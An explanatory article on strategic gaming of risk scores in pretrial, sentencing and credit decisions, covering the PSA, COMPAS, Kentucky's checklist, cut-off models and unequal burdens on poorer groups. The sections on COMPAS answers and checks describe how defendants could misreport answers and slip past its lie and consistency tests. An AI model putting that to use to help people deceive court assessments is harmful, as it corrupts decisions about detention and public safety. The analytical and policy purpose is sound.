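# Strategic gaming of risk scores in criminal justice and credit

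## Risk scores, cut-offs and what defendants stand to gain

A risk score is a number that a court, prison or lender computes from facts about a person to estimate the chance of some outcome, such as rearrest, a missed court date or loan default. The institution sorts people into classes by score and treats the classes differently. A defendant in the low-risk class may wait for trial at home, while one in the high-risk class waits in jail. People who know this have a reason to change the facts that go into their score, and some of those changes do not affect their actual risk. Economists and computer scientists use the term strategic classification for the study of decision rules applied to people who know the rule and adjust to it.

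### Building a score

Most scores in criminal justice are weighted sums. The developer takes records of past cases, finds out which facts went along with the bad outcome, and gives each fact a weight. For a new person, an official fills in the same items and adds up the points:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the answer to one item, and each w is that item's weight. The agency divides the range of possible totals into classes, often low, moderate and high. A cut-off is the score at which a person moves from one class to the next.

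The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple example. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Judges see it soon after an arrest, when they decide whether the defendant goes free until trial and on what terms. Nobody has to interview the defendant. Officials work from the current charge, the defendant's age and the adult criminal record; juvenile records do not count. Nine factors produce a score for missing court, a score for a new arrest and a yes-or-no flag for a violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for the new-arrest score:

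| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at current arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total can reach 13. Software converts it to a scale from 1 to 6, on which 0 points gives a 1, 5 or 6 points give a 4, and anything from 9 to 13 gives a 6. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction has six points and scores 4. A 23-year-old with the same record has four points and scores 3. Each locality then writes a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix, but the judge can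 still decide otherwise.

COMPAS, which the company Northpointe (now equivant) first developed in 1998, uses both criminal records and interviews. Some items are counts from the record, such as arrests and jail sentences. For others, an interviewer asks the person questions such as how often they moved in the last twelve months, whether they have a job, and how many of their friends have ever been arrested. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer the questionnaire when they are booked into jail, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Many of the answers do not affect the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), equivant objected to a paper that counted 137 inputs, because most of them describe a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales*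 (2009) lists three components of the general recidivism scale, which are criminal involvement, problems with work and education, and drug items. The company does not disclose the exact weights.

COMPAS also differs from the PSA in that its final score is relative. The software compares a person's raw score with those of a norm group, a large sample of people already assessed, and reports the decile. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) classes deciles 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A person in decile 4 scores higher than about 30% of the norm group and lower than about 60% of it. Agencies choose among several norm groups, so different agencies can put two people with identical answers in different risk classes.

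### Why the class matters more than the number

Decisions usually depend on the defendant's risk class, not the exact score. At bail, Kentucky's pretrial officers used to tell judges over the phone whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk, without giving the points. For probation and other supervision, Northpointe advises agencies to pick a cut-off, such as decile 8, and supervise everyone at or above it at a level fixed by policy. It adds that rural agencies tend to tolerate less risk than urban ones. Corrections departments also use COMPAS for placement and case management, parole boards in some states consult risk scores, and federal prisons have their own score, PATTERN.

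The link between score and outcome is looser at sentencing. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news site, describes the case of Eric Loomis. COMPAS rated him high risk on every dimension, and he received a sentence with at least six years in prison. He argued that he could not properly challenge the score because its formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, partly because the score was only one of many pieces of information.

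Kentucky's old checklist makes the arithmetic easy to follow. From March 2011 to mid-2013 it had twelve yes-or-no items and a maximum of 24 points, with 0 to 5 low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, reproduces the points. Take a defendant with a pending case (7 points), a past failure to appear (2), misdemeanor convictions (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2). That makes 13, which is moderate. If the pretrial officer cannot verify that the defendant has a means of support, the total goes up by one and the defendant is high risk. A defendant with all 24 points, on the other hand, could shed ten of them and still be high risk at 14. (Hardly anyone scored that high: totals above 17 were rare.)

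COMPAS has the same feature, though it is less visible. In its composite norm group, the top decile of the general recidivism scale runs from a raw score of 0.6 to 1.9, while each of the five deciles below it is 0.2 wide. A defendant at 1.8 can therefore lower their score by a full point and stay in decile 10, while one at 0.25 needs to lower it by only 0.05 to move from high risk to medium risk.

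Grouping the deciles into classes discards information about risk. New York's state justice agency, DCJS, followed people on probation and found that rearrest rates rose steadily from 9.1% in COMPAS decile 1 to 64.1% in decile 10. The rates by class were 16.9% for low, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. People in decile 1 and people in decile 4 are all labelled "low", so anyone who reads only the label will treat them alike.

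### What a cut-off was worth in Kentucky

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a change in Kentucky law to measure part of what defendants gain by scoring below a cut-off. On June 8, 2011, the law began recommending release without money bail for every defendant below 14 points, and it made no recommendation for those at 14 or above. The scoring stayed the same and judges already had access to the risk classes, so the recommendation was the main thing that changed at the cut-off.

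The legislature set a generous cut-off. About 90% of cases fell below it, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants scoring just below 14 with those just above it, using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law, those just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of that gap arose because defendants just above 14 are labelled high rather than moderate and more often have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation itself.

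Albright then corrected for the fact that some judges may have started hearing the risk class at the same time as the recommendation, since mentioning the class to them was optional before the law. The line between low and moderate risk allows a check because the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been consulting the classes in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%, since only 16% of defendants scoring 14 points got release without money bail. The period before the law lasted under three months, so it gives a noisy estimate.

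A defendant whose score falls from 14 to 13 gains both the better label and the recommendation. Albright's equations imply that the two together were worth between 6.2 and 12.7 points. Lowering the score further within the moderate class brought almost no benefit, because judges were about equally lenient across the range from 6 to 13.

Why would a recommendation move judges who already knew the risk class? Albright's explanation is blame. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and M the blame the judge then takes. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D what detention costs the judge. The judge sets money bail when

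q × D < p × M.

The data fit the explanation that this recommendation lowered M by letting judges point to the legislature when a release went wrong, so that more defendants went free at the same p. If it had only carried information about p, it should have had no effect. Yet release without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points even among misdemeanor defendants with zero points, whose low risk was obvious to any judge. This matters for gaming because a defendant below the cut-off benefits from a lower M whether or not p has changed.

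### Judges who go their own way

Defendants still had only a modest amount to gain from scoring just under the cut-off. Even with the recommendation in place, only roughly three in ten Kentucky defendants just under it were released without money bail. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation just had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Departures like these are common. A 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal advocacy group, found that risk tools meant to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them. So how much a defendant gains from a lower score depends on the judge. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, estimated that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5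 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon after.

Judges also tend to depart from recommendations to release more often than from recommendations to detain. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges agreed with 84% of recommendations to detain and 47% of recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited by The Appeal. This reduces what a defendant gains from a low score but does much less to protect a defendant with a high one, so defendants still have a reason to stay out of the highest risk class.

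### Gaming, misreporting and improvement

Gaming means changing the score without changing the real risk, whether or not the person breaks any rule. Suppose someone on probation expects a new COMPAS assessment, which covers time spent in work or school over the past year. They enroll in a course and never attend. They can truthfully report the enrollment, but they are as likely to be rearrested as before.

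Misreporting is gaming by giving false or incomplete information, as when a defendant tells the interviewer that none of their friends has ever been arrested and most of them have. (COMPAS has checks meant to catch some false answers.)

Improvement means changing the score by changing the real risk. If the person on probation goes to the classes, finds steady work and as a result stops stealing, both the score and the risk of reoffending fall. This person can look identical on the form to the one who never attended.

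How much defendants can change their scores depends on the items. Static items, such as age at first arrest or an old conviction, are fixed, while dynamic items, such as employment or courses completed, can still change. Early statistical tools relied mainly on static items, and the Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) describes a later generation that added dynamic ones. Developers disagree about whether to include them. Northpointe argues in its guide that a risk scale should have dynamic items so that an agency can see risk change over time. The guide also cites others who prefer criminal history alone because they consider it more objective and reliable. By the time of an arrest, defendants can change almost nothing in the PSA, so they can do little to lower their scores, whether by gaming or by real improvement.

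Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Lenders face the same problem, except that a credit score rises as the estimated chance of default falls, so the borrower wants a higher score and the cut-off is a minimum. As Camner McKay notes, a lender may recommend refusing applications below a threshold but let an employee make the final decision, much as Kentucky let the judge decide. A borrower at 619 who applies to a lender that wants 620 needs to gain a point, whereas a Kentucky defendant at 14 needed to lose one.

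## How people respond to a cut-off

A Kentucky defendant one point away from the moderate class would probably be more likely to game the score than one seven points away. The standard model of strategic classification formalizes this expectation, and can be used to calculate the scores from which people will game a cut-off and the cut-off a decision-maker should choose given that behavior.

### The model

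Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a decision-maker and the people it classifies. One of their examples is a school that has learned that the number of books in a child's home predicts success in class. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody will read. The game has three steps:

1. The decision-maker announces a rule and commits to it.
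2. Each person, knowing the rule, compares what the better class is worth with the manipulation cost, which is what it takes in money, effort or risk to change the facts the rule looks at. People who would gain more than they pay make the cheapest change that works. Everyone else stays put.
3. The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed facts. It wants to class people as they deserved before they changed anything, so back in step 1 it has to anticipate step 2.

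In symbols, a person with features x chooses the features y that maximize

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and a rejected person moves only if some accepted y costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues had admissions in mind, where a higher score is better. With a risk score the person wants to move down, but the reasoning is the same.

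Take a risk score from 0 to 100 on which 60 and above is high-risk. Avoiding the high-risk class is worth 10 units to everyone, and each point off the score costs 2 units. A person whose true score is s, with s at 60 or more, has to shed s − 60 points (plus a hair's breadth to get strictly below 60, which the arithmetic can ignore). That pays when

2 × (s − 60) < 10, so when s < 65.

Suppose a score below 60 is worth 10 units to a person, and lowering the score costs 2 units per point. Someone at 61 spends 2 units and comes out 8 ahead, and someone at 64 spends 8 and comes out 2 ahead. Someone at 66 would have to spend 12 units to gain 10, so they do nothing. People already below 60 also do nothing. The gaming range therefore runs from 60 to 65, and its width is the gain divided by the cost per point, 10 / 2 = 5 points. People in this range lower their scores to just under 60 and no further,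 because going lower brings no extra gain. The measured scores pile up just under the cut-off and leave a gap between 60 and 65.

The width of the gaming range depends on how much the risk class affects the outcome. Suppose the 10 units are the value of going free for certain. Albright estimates that falling below the cut-off in Kentucky raised the chance of release without money bail by at most 12.7 percentage points. With an effect of that size, the better class would be worth 1.27 units, and the gaming range would shrink from 5 points to about 0.6.

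The model holds real risk fixed, so it leaves out people who get a better score by changing whether they offend. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between manipulation and real improvement. Manipulation is worthwhile near the threshold. If real improvement is easy, people improve before manipulation becomes worthwhile, but if it is hard, everyone who tries to get a better score manipulates.

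### Moving the cut-off

The decision-maker knows that anyone can profitably take up to 5 points off their score, so it can announce a cut-off of 55 instead of 60. A person truly at 60 would then have to shed 5 points at a cost of 10 units, which is no better than doing nothing, and the cost is higher for anyone above 60. The only people who still game their scores are those truly between 55 and 60, who are truly low-risk but would otherwise be classed as high-risk.

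| Cut-off | High-risk people who get the low class | Low-risk people who get the high class | Low-risk people who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | true scores 60 to 65 | none | none |
| 57.5 | 60 to 62.5 | none | 57.5 to 60, up to 5 units |
| 55 | none | none | 55 to 60, up to 10 units |
| 52.5 | none | 57.5 to 60 | 52.5 to 57.5, up to 10 units |

The decision-maker makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 55, but starts making them with a lower one because some low-risk people no longer find it worthwhile to change their scores enough to cross it.

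Lowering the cut-off does not reduce the amount of gaming. Suppose the true scores are evenly spread, with 100 people in each one-point band. At a cut-off of 60, the 500 people between 60 and 65 spend 5 units each on average, or 2,500 in all, and are wrongly classed as low-risk. At a cut-off of 55, the 500 people between 55 and 60 spend the same total and are correctly classed as low-risk. They would have received that class without spending anything if nobody could game. The lower cut-off therefore shifts the burden of gaming from high-risk people to low-risk people.

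Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule is always a threshold when the costs of gaming are separable. In the simplest case, this means that each state has a cost, and moving to a more costly state costs the difference. For example, going from owning 50 books to owning 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. Their algorithm takes a sample of people whose true class is known, works out who would get past each candidate threshold after gaming, and keeps the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. With enough data, its accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best that any rule can achieve against people who game. For arbitrary cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist. Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when they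 simulated only a little gaming and got the costs somewhat wrong.

A more elaborate rule would probably not do much better than a well-placed cut-off. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) finds that the most accurate rule is either a single threshold or a rule with two cuts, even when people can partly imitate compliance. Someone who also cares about what people spend to raise their scores has reason to consider rules without a sudden jump, where the last point no longer brings a gain of 10 units.

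Moving the cut-off from 60 to 55 is right only if the decision-maker knows the manipulation cost. If shedding a point costs 2.5 units, people can profitably shed only 4, and everyone truly between 59 and 60 is wrongly classed as high-risk. If it costs 1.25 units, they can shed 8, and people truly between 60 and 63 still get through. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) drops the assumption of known costs and lets the uncertainty depend on the decision rule. That seems realistic for a court or a lender, because a stricter cut-off might create a market for advisers who make points cheaper to shed. The paper is mainly theoretical, and nobody appears to have a good estimate of what it costs a defendant to shed a point.

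### What low-risk people pay

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) objected that work on gaming had considered only the institution's accuracy. For each person who deserves a favorable classification, they take the least money or effort that person would need to get it, whether or not the person would choose to spend it. They define a rule's social burden as the average of these amounts.

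The example assumes that everyone truly below 60 deserves the low class and that these people are spread evenly from 0 to 60. A cut-off of 60 puts no burden on them. If the decision-maker lowers the cut-off by d points, with d up to 5, the burden is d²/60 units per person, which is 0.10 at 57.5 and 0.42 at 55. The number of high-risk people wrongly classed as low falls in a straight line, so lowering the cut-off to 57.5 removes half of these mistakes at a quarter of the burden imposed at 55. The burden added per mistake removed keeps rising and is highest over roughly the last half-point.

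Milli and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in their model. As the cut-off gets stricter, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any cut-off that is more accurate than the one the institution would have used without gaming therefore carries a higher burden. They conclude that institutions will often do best between the two extremes, or between 60 and 55 in the example. Their proof assumes that getting a better score always takes some effort or money, and that a person with better prospects always has less to do to reach a given score. The second assumption is strong for risk scores, since two people with the same chance of rearrest can face very different obstacles.

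Milli and colleagues define the deserving as those who turn out well, whatever their score. In New York, about 36% of probationers in the top COMPAS decile were not rearrested. By this definition they are among the deserving people who bear the burden, and they would have to lower their scores the most to get below a cut-off.

A further argument against the strictest cut-off is that gentler ones can also be stable, meaning that the agency has no reason to move them after seeing how people respond. A cut-off of 60 is not stable. The people who bunch just below it all have true scores of 60 to 65, so an agency that follows them up will find that they are rearrested like high-risk people and will want to move the cut-off below the group. People then adjust, and a new group forms below the new cut-off. With an even spread of scores and equal weight on both kinds of mistake, this stops when at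 least half the group is truly low-risk, which is the case at any cut-off from 57.5 down to 55. Milli and colleagues show that stable cut-offs generally form an interval with the strictest sensible one at its end. All the others in the interval carry a lower burden.

They also ran their model on credit data, where a higher score is better and tightening means raising the minimum. The sample had 301,536 scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, and lenders typically ask for 58 on that scale for their best rates. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the minimum added more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones at every cost per point they tried. They assumed those costs and did not observe anyone changing a score, so the exercise shows how existing score gaps affect the burden, but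 not how large the effect is.

### When a point costs some people more

So far, changing a score by one point has been a burden of 2 units for everyone. Now suppose the burden is 4 units for a poorer group, because its members have less free time, no lawyer, or less money, so that the same fee hurts them more. Their scores are spread like everyone else's, and the decision-maker has to use one cut-off for both groups.

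With the cut-off at 55, the better-off group is still classed perfectly. A poorer person whose true score is 56 spends 4 units to be classed as low-risk, but this would take 10 units at 57.5 and 16 at 59. Poorer people with true scores between 57.5 and 60 therefore leave their scores unchanged and are wrongly classed as high-risk. The decision-maker can avoid this by setting the cut-off at 57.5, which classes the poorer group perfectly, but then better-off people with true scores between 60 and 62.5 can spend enough to be classed as low-risk.

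*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that this holds in general. Each group has a cut-off that would classify it without error, and any sensible common cut-off lies between the two. The only errors such a cut-off can make are passing undeserving members of the group with lower costs and rejecting deserving members of the group with higher costs. These errors can arise from the difference in the costs of responding alone, without prejudice or any difference in risk.

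In the example, total error is 2.5 points for any cut-off from 55 to 57.5. At 56, for instance, better-off people from 60 to 61 get through and poorer people from 58.5 to 60 are shut out. Hu and colleagues derive this result for groups of equal size, evenly spread scores, and improvements that are equally hard at every score. If a score gets harder to improve the better it already is, the most accurate cut-off is the one that classifies the better-off group correctly. If it gets easier, the most accurate cut-off is the one that does so for the poorer group.

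Group size also matters. If the poorer group makes up 30% of the people scored, the number of people misclassified is proportional to 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 with a cut-off of 55 and 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 with a cut-off of 57.5. An agency that only minimizes mistakes picks 55, and every mistake falls on the poorer group. An agency that is blamed more for a release that goes wrong than for a needless detention will also prefer the stricter cut-off of 55, even when the groups are equally large.

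Milli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the groups' burdens. If each point gained is κ times as burdensome for the poorer group and the scores are otherwise alike, the gap between the groups' burdens is (κ − 1) times the better-off group's burden. Here κ is 2, so at a cut-off of 55 the deserving poor bear an average burden of 0.83 units each, against 0.42 for the better-off. Each further tightening of the cut-off widens the gap.

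Hu and colleagues prove that subsidizing the poorer group's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the agency starts with a cut-off of 57.5 and then pays half of the poorer group's costs, so that everyone pays 2 units per point. It can now move the cut-off to 55 and make no mistakes, and it will want to do so if the subsidy is cheap enough. A poorer person truly at 58 used to pay 2 units for the low-risk class and now pays 6, even with the subsidy. One truly at 56 used to pay nothing and now pays 2. Better-off people between 55 and 60 also pay more, and those between 60 and 62.5 lose the low-risk class, so only the agency gains.

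The result depends on the agency tightening its cut-off in response. If the cut-off had been 55 all along, the same subsidy would have halved the poorer group's costs and let everyone scoring between 57.5 and 60 get under it. Hu and colleagues therefore advise institutions that offer help to leave their cut-off unchanged. They also find cases in which everyone, including the decision-maker, would prefer that nobody could change their score. The example with a cut-off of 55 is one, because if scores were fixed and the cut-off were 60, both groups would be classified correctly at no cost.

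### Whether people behave like this

The model relies on the strong assumptions that people know the rule before they act, know their own score, and can work out the easiest way to cross the cut-off.

In much of criminal justice, people have no chance to respond to a cut-off. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that people can respond to a rule only if they can anticipate it, so the model does not fit facts that are already settled, such as past criminal history. Nearly all the items on the PSA are facts of this kind. For scores with dynamic items, the obstacle is a lack of information. A person facing a COMPAS assessment knows neither the weights nor the norm group, so they can hardly tell whether they are 1 point or 10 from the cut-off.

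Failure to cross the cut-off matters more after the decision-maker has moved it. Suppose that only a share r of the people who would profit from crossing manage it. At a cut-off of 60, the mistakes are the high-risk people who cross, 5r points' worth. At 55, they are the low-risk people who fail to cross, 5 × (1 − r) points' worth. If people are spread evenly across scores and both mistakes count equally, moving the cut-off improves accuracy only if r is above one half, because the stricter cut-off relies on low-risk people to game competently. Secrecy makes this worse, because someone at 57 who believes that the cut-off is still 60 does nothing and is wrongly classed as high-risk. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* uses "price of opacity" for the accuracy lost when people have to guess the rule, and shows that strategic behavior can turn small errors in guessing into large errors in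 classification.

Even people who know how a score is calculated often divide their effort badly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans how a family member should spend ten hours preparing a college application that an AI system would score. The screen showed the true weight of each part of the application. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any after that added 1. When the parts had similar weights, 21 of 27 people found the best split between two parts, and 14 of 25 found it among four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 found it for two parts and 1 of 24 for four. People typically spent too little time on the heaviest part, about four hours too little in the version with four unequal weights. In that version, 18 of the 24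 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, though the best split gave it none.

The family member in the study was imaginary, so nothing was at stake, and a defendant facing jail might think harder. But nobody shows a defendant a bar chart of the weights. The study also does not measure r directly, since a poor split of hours can still be enough to cross a cut-off. It does show which mistakes to expect. With the risk score, a person at 62 who overestimates how much a course lowers the score may finish it, land at 61 and still be high-risk. Another at 64 may underestimate the effect and never try, and a third at 58 may take a course without needing to. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such errors can help or hurt the decision-maker, and that they hurt when more deserving than undeserving people fall short.

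More recent work replaces the perfect calculator with psychology. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build three findings from behavioral economics into the model:

- Loss aversion: a cost weighs more than a gain of the same size. Their default multiplies losses by 2.25.
- Rough self-assessment: people know their chances only to the nearest step, as a student after an exam might guess "70 to 80".
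- Distorted probabilities: people overrate small chances and underrate large ones, so that an 80% chance can feel like 60%.

Adding only the loss factor to the example makes each point feel as if it costs 4.5 units instead of 2, which shrinks the gaming range from 5 points to about 2.2. A decision-maker who moved the cut-off to 55, assuming that people calculate rationally, would then wrongly class as high-risk everyone whose true score is between about 57.2 and 60. Lv and colleagues call this over-defense. It affects ordinary loss-averse people in the same way that the higher price affects the poorer group. In under-defense, the opposite failure, people change their scores by more than the model predicts, perhaps because they fear falling just short, and high-risk people get through.

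Lv and colleagues trained a classifier on the assumption that people calculate perfectly, then tested it on simulated people with these biases. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.5% on a credit data set and by 5 to 9 percentage points on the other five data sets. A second classifier, trained to account for the biases, reached 82.4% on the credit data, but it was tested on the kind of behavior it had been built for. When the simulated people did calculate perfectly, it did slightly worse than the first on three of the six data sets. To estimate the biases in real people, an agency would also need to see their facts both before and after they changed them, and it usually sees only the changed version. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a cut-off that assumes perfect calculation than for any particular replacement.

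People may copy others instead of calculating. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who look for someone similar who got the good decision and copy that person. In the example, a person at 62 who knows somebody accepted at 57 would aim for about 57, use 10 units of effort where a little over 4 would have been enough, and so gain nothing overall. If the only accepted person they know is at 50, copying would take 24 units and they would give up. Who games the score then depends on whom people know as well as on the rule, so the sharp edge at 65 disappears. The evidence is again from simulation.

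Advice from AI models could make people respond more as the standard model predicts. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loans and hiring. The simulated people did not know the scoring rule and spent their effort as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 recommended. In most settings, their scores rose on average about as much as if they had known the rule and responded as the standard model predicts. With GPT-5's advice, scores rose more than that in two settings. Part of the gain was improvement rather than gaming, since the options in the loan setting included raising income and reducing debt as well as opening credit lines. Real people may not follow such advice, and it is easier to guess how a loan application is scored than how a COMPAS scale works. But anyone with a phone can now get this help, so not knowing the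 weights prevents less gaming than it did when Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their survey.

The share who respond, r, is therefore likely to differ between places and to rise over time. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest starting with the cut-off that would be right without gaming and tightening it only gradually as people learn. In the agency example, the agency would begin at 60 and watch for people clustering just below it. If few people have learned to get below the cut-off, moving it to 55 mostly punishes low-risk people who do not know they need to.

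## What a defendant can change

In the standard model of gaming, a person can lower their score with a known amount of effort per point. With real risk scores, the effort depends on which input the person tries to change. Nobody can undo a conviction from ten years ago, whereas an answer about drug use can change in the middle of an interview, and a steady work history takes a year to build.

| Input | Examples | Who controls it | Cost of moving it | Gaming or improvement |
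|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | Age at first arrest, old convictions | Nobody, though clerks can correct mistakes | No price is enough | Neither |
| Answers | Drug use, address, attitudes | The defendant and the interviewer | Almost nothing, plus the risk of exposure | Misreporting if false |
| Conduct over months | Work, treatment, going to court | Mostly the defendant | Months of effort | Improvement if it lowers the real risk |
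| Charge and conviction | Degree of the charge, length of the sentence | Prosecutor, lawyers and judge | Bargaining, often a guilty plea | Usually gaming |

### Fixed history

A few items in the record change with time alone. The PSA's new-arrest score gives defendants 2 fewer points once they turn 23 and stops counting a missed court date after two years. COMPAS scores also fall with age. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reconstructed part of the formula from Broward County data. They conjecture that each year of age up to about 33 lowers the raw score for general recidivism by 0.056. At that rate, a person in deciles 5 to 9 of the composite norm group, which are each 0.2 wide, would need about three and a half years to drop one decile by aging. Defendants cannot speed up this drop, which is warranted because younger people reoffend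 more.

Records also contain mistakes. Rudin and colleagues cite people who received a wrong COMPAS score because of errors in their criminal history and had no way to correct it after the decision. Correcting an entry technically meets the definition of gaming, since it changes the score without changing the real risk. But it makes the score more accurate, so an agency should welcome it. Defendants have no reason to report errors in their favor. At least one such error, in a scoring system other than COMPAS, led to the release of a person who committed a murder while on bail.

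### Answers to questions

Tools that estimate the same risk can differ widely in how much they rely on the defendant's answers. The PSA estimates the chance of a missed court date without asking the defendant anything. The COMPAS scale for failure to appear has 18 items on Northpointe's 2009 list, and 11 of them are questions for the defendant, such as whether they have a regular address, how long they have lived there, whom they live with and how often they contact their family.

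The general recidivism score also uses many of the defendant's answers. Besides age, Rudin and colleagues count 4 items on criminal involvement, 12 on work and education and 10 on substance abuse. They found all 4 criminal involvement items in public records but none of the other 22, most of which come from the defendant. The weights are secret, so the 22 may still matter less than the 4. Rudin and colleagues also found many defendants with long records and low scores. Data errors or favorable answers about work and drugs could explain these cases.

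Giving a false answer takes no money and hardly any effort, but there is a risk that someone will check it, which varies by question. An officer can call an employer or visit an address, but nobody can check how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage compared with others, which is also a COMPAS question. Attitudes are just as hard to verify. O'Leary (2025) points out that several widely used tools base the score partly on what defendants think of the criminal legal system, which O'Leary calls ideological testing. A defendant who distrusts the courts can claim to respect them.

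Defendants can sometimes lower their risk scores without lying. One question on the failure-to-appear scale is whether there is a telephone at the residence, and a cell phone counts. A defendant can buy a prepaid phone the day before the interview and truthfully say yes. The same purchase is an improvement if the defendant appears in court because of a reminder sent to that phone, and gaming if the phone is never used.

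People may also tell lies that don't help them. Someone who understates how many of their friends have been arrested gets a lower score for criminal associates, but Northpointe does not list that scale among the items in either recidivism score. A few lines earlier in the same document, Northpointe calls criminal associates a primary factor in general recidivism, so even a careful reader could not tell whether the lie would help.

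### How COMPAS checks the answers

Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), which answers questions from agencies, describes three checks. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* adds detail on two of them.

- The defensiveness test, or Lie Scale, looks for answers that are too good to be true. Some items ask about feeling unhappy or angry, and a person who answers "never" to such questions is probably lying or careless.
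- The random responding test compares 37 pairs of items whose answers usually go together. Someone who ticks boxes without reading will contradict themselves across many pairs.
- The inconsistency test compares the person's predicted risk with their social history and risk factors. If these clash badly, the software generally recommends a further interview and more data.

All three tests alert staff but do not change the score. Northpointe set them to flag the 5% to 10% of people whose answers look most suspect, so the threshold depends on how unusual the answers are, not on known cases of lying. If 200 of 1,000 people give false answers, a test that flags 100 people misses at least half of the liars. The guide states that the threshold for random responding gives a reliable true positive rate, but no one can establish that rate from a percentile without knowing who actually answered at random.

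equivant, in *Are Validated Assessments Worth the Hype?*, promises agencies that it will know when someone tries to game the test. That is more than these checks can deliver. A careful liar admits to getting angry now and then, answers related questions the same way and invents a steady job. The Lie Scale items that the guide describes concern moods, and the paired items only expose answers that clash. The inconsistency test might catch a person with a long record who reports an orderly life, but it could just as easily flag an honest person who has put their life in order. How many people lie in practice is a question for field studies.

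The interviewer can also affect the result. Agencies can have people fill in the questionnaire alone, answer questions read from a script, or work through them in a guided conversation. Staff can then override the resulting risk level, and Northpointe expects overrides in 8% to 15% of cases. A defendant who makes a good impression may therefore get a lower risk level without changing any answer, and officials can also alter scores for their own reasons.

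### Conduct over months

Interviewers using COMPAS ask how much the person has worked or studied in the last twelve months, and the most favorable answer is full time for all twelve. Someone who starts a full-time job today and keeps it can honestly give that answer in a year.

Northpointe suggests reassessing people at least eight to twelve months after the first assessment. The software carries the static items forward, so only the dynamic questions need new answers. Northpointe recommends the wait because early changes may be ones that the system imposed, such as a place in treatment or a job that an officer arranged. Later, staff can see whether the person stays sober and keeps the job. The wait also makes gaming harder. Enrolling in a course for a week is easy, but someone who only wants a better score has to keep up the appearance for most of a year, and by then has done much of what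 real improvement requires.

Going to court is the clearest case of improvement, because the item on past failures to appear measures behavior the court wants to predict. A defendant who attends every hearing avoids up to 2 points on the PSA's new-arrest score and directly shows that they return to court.

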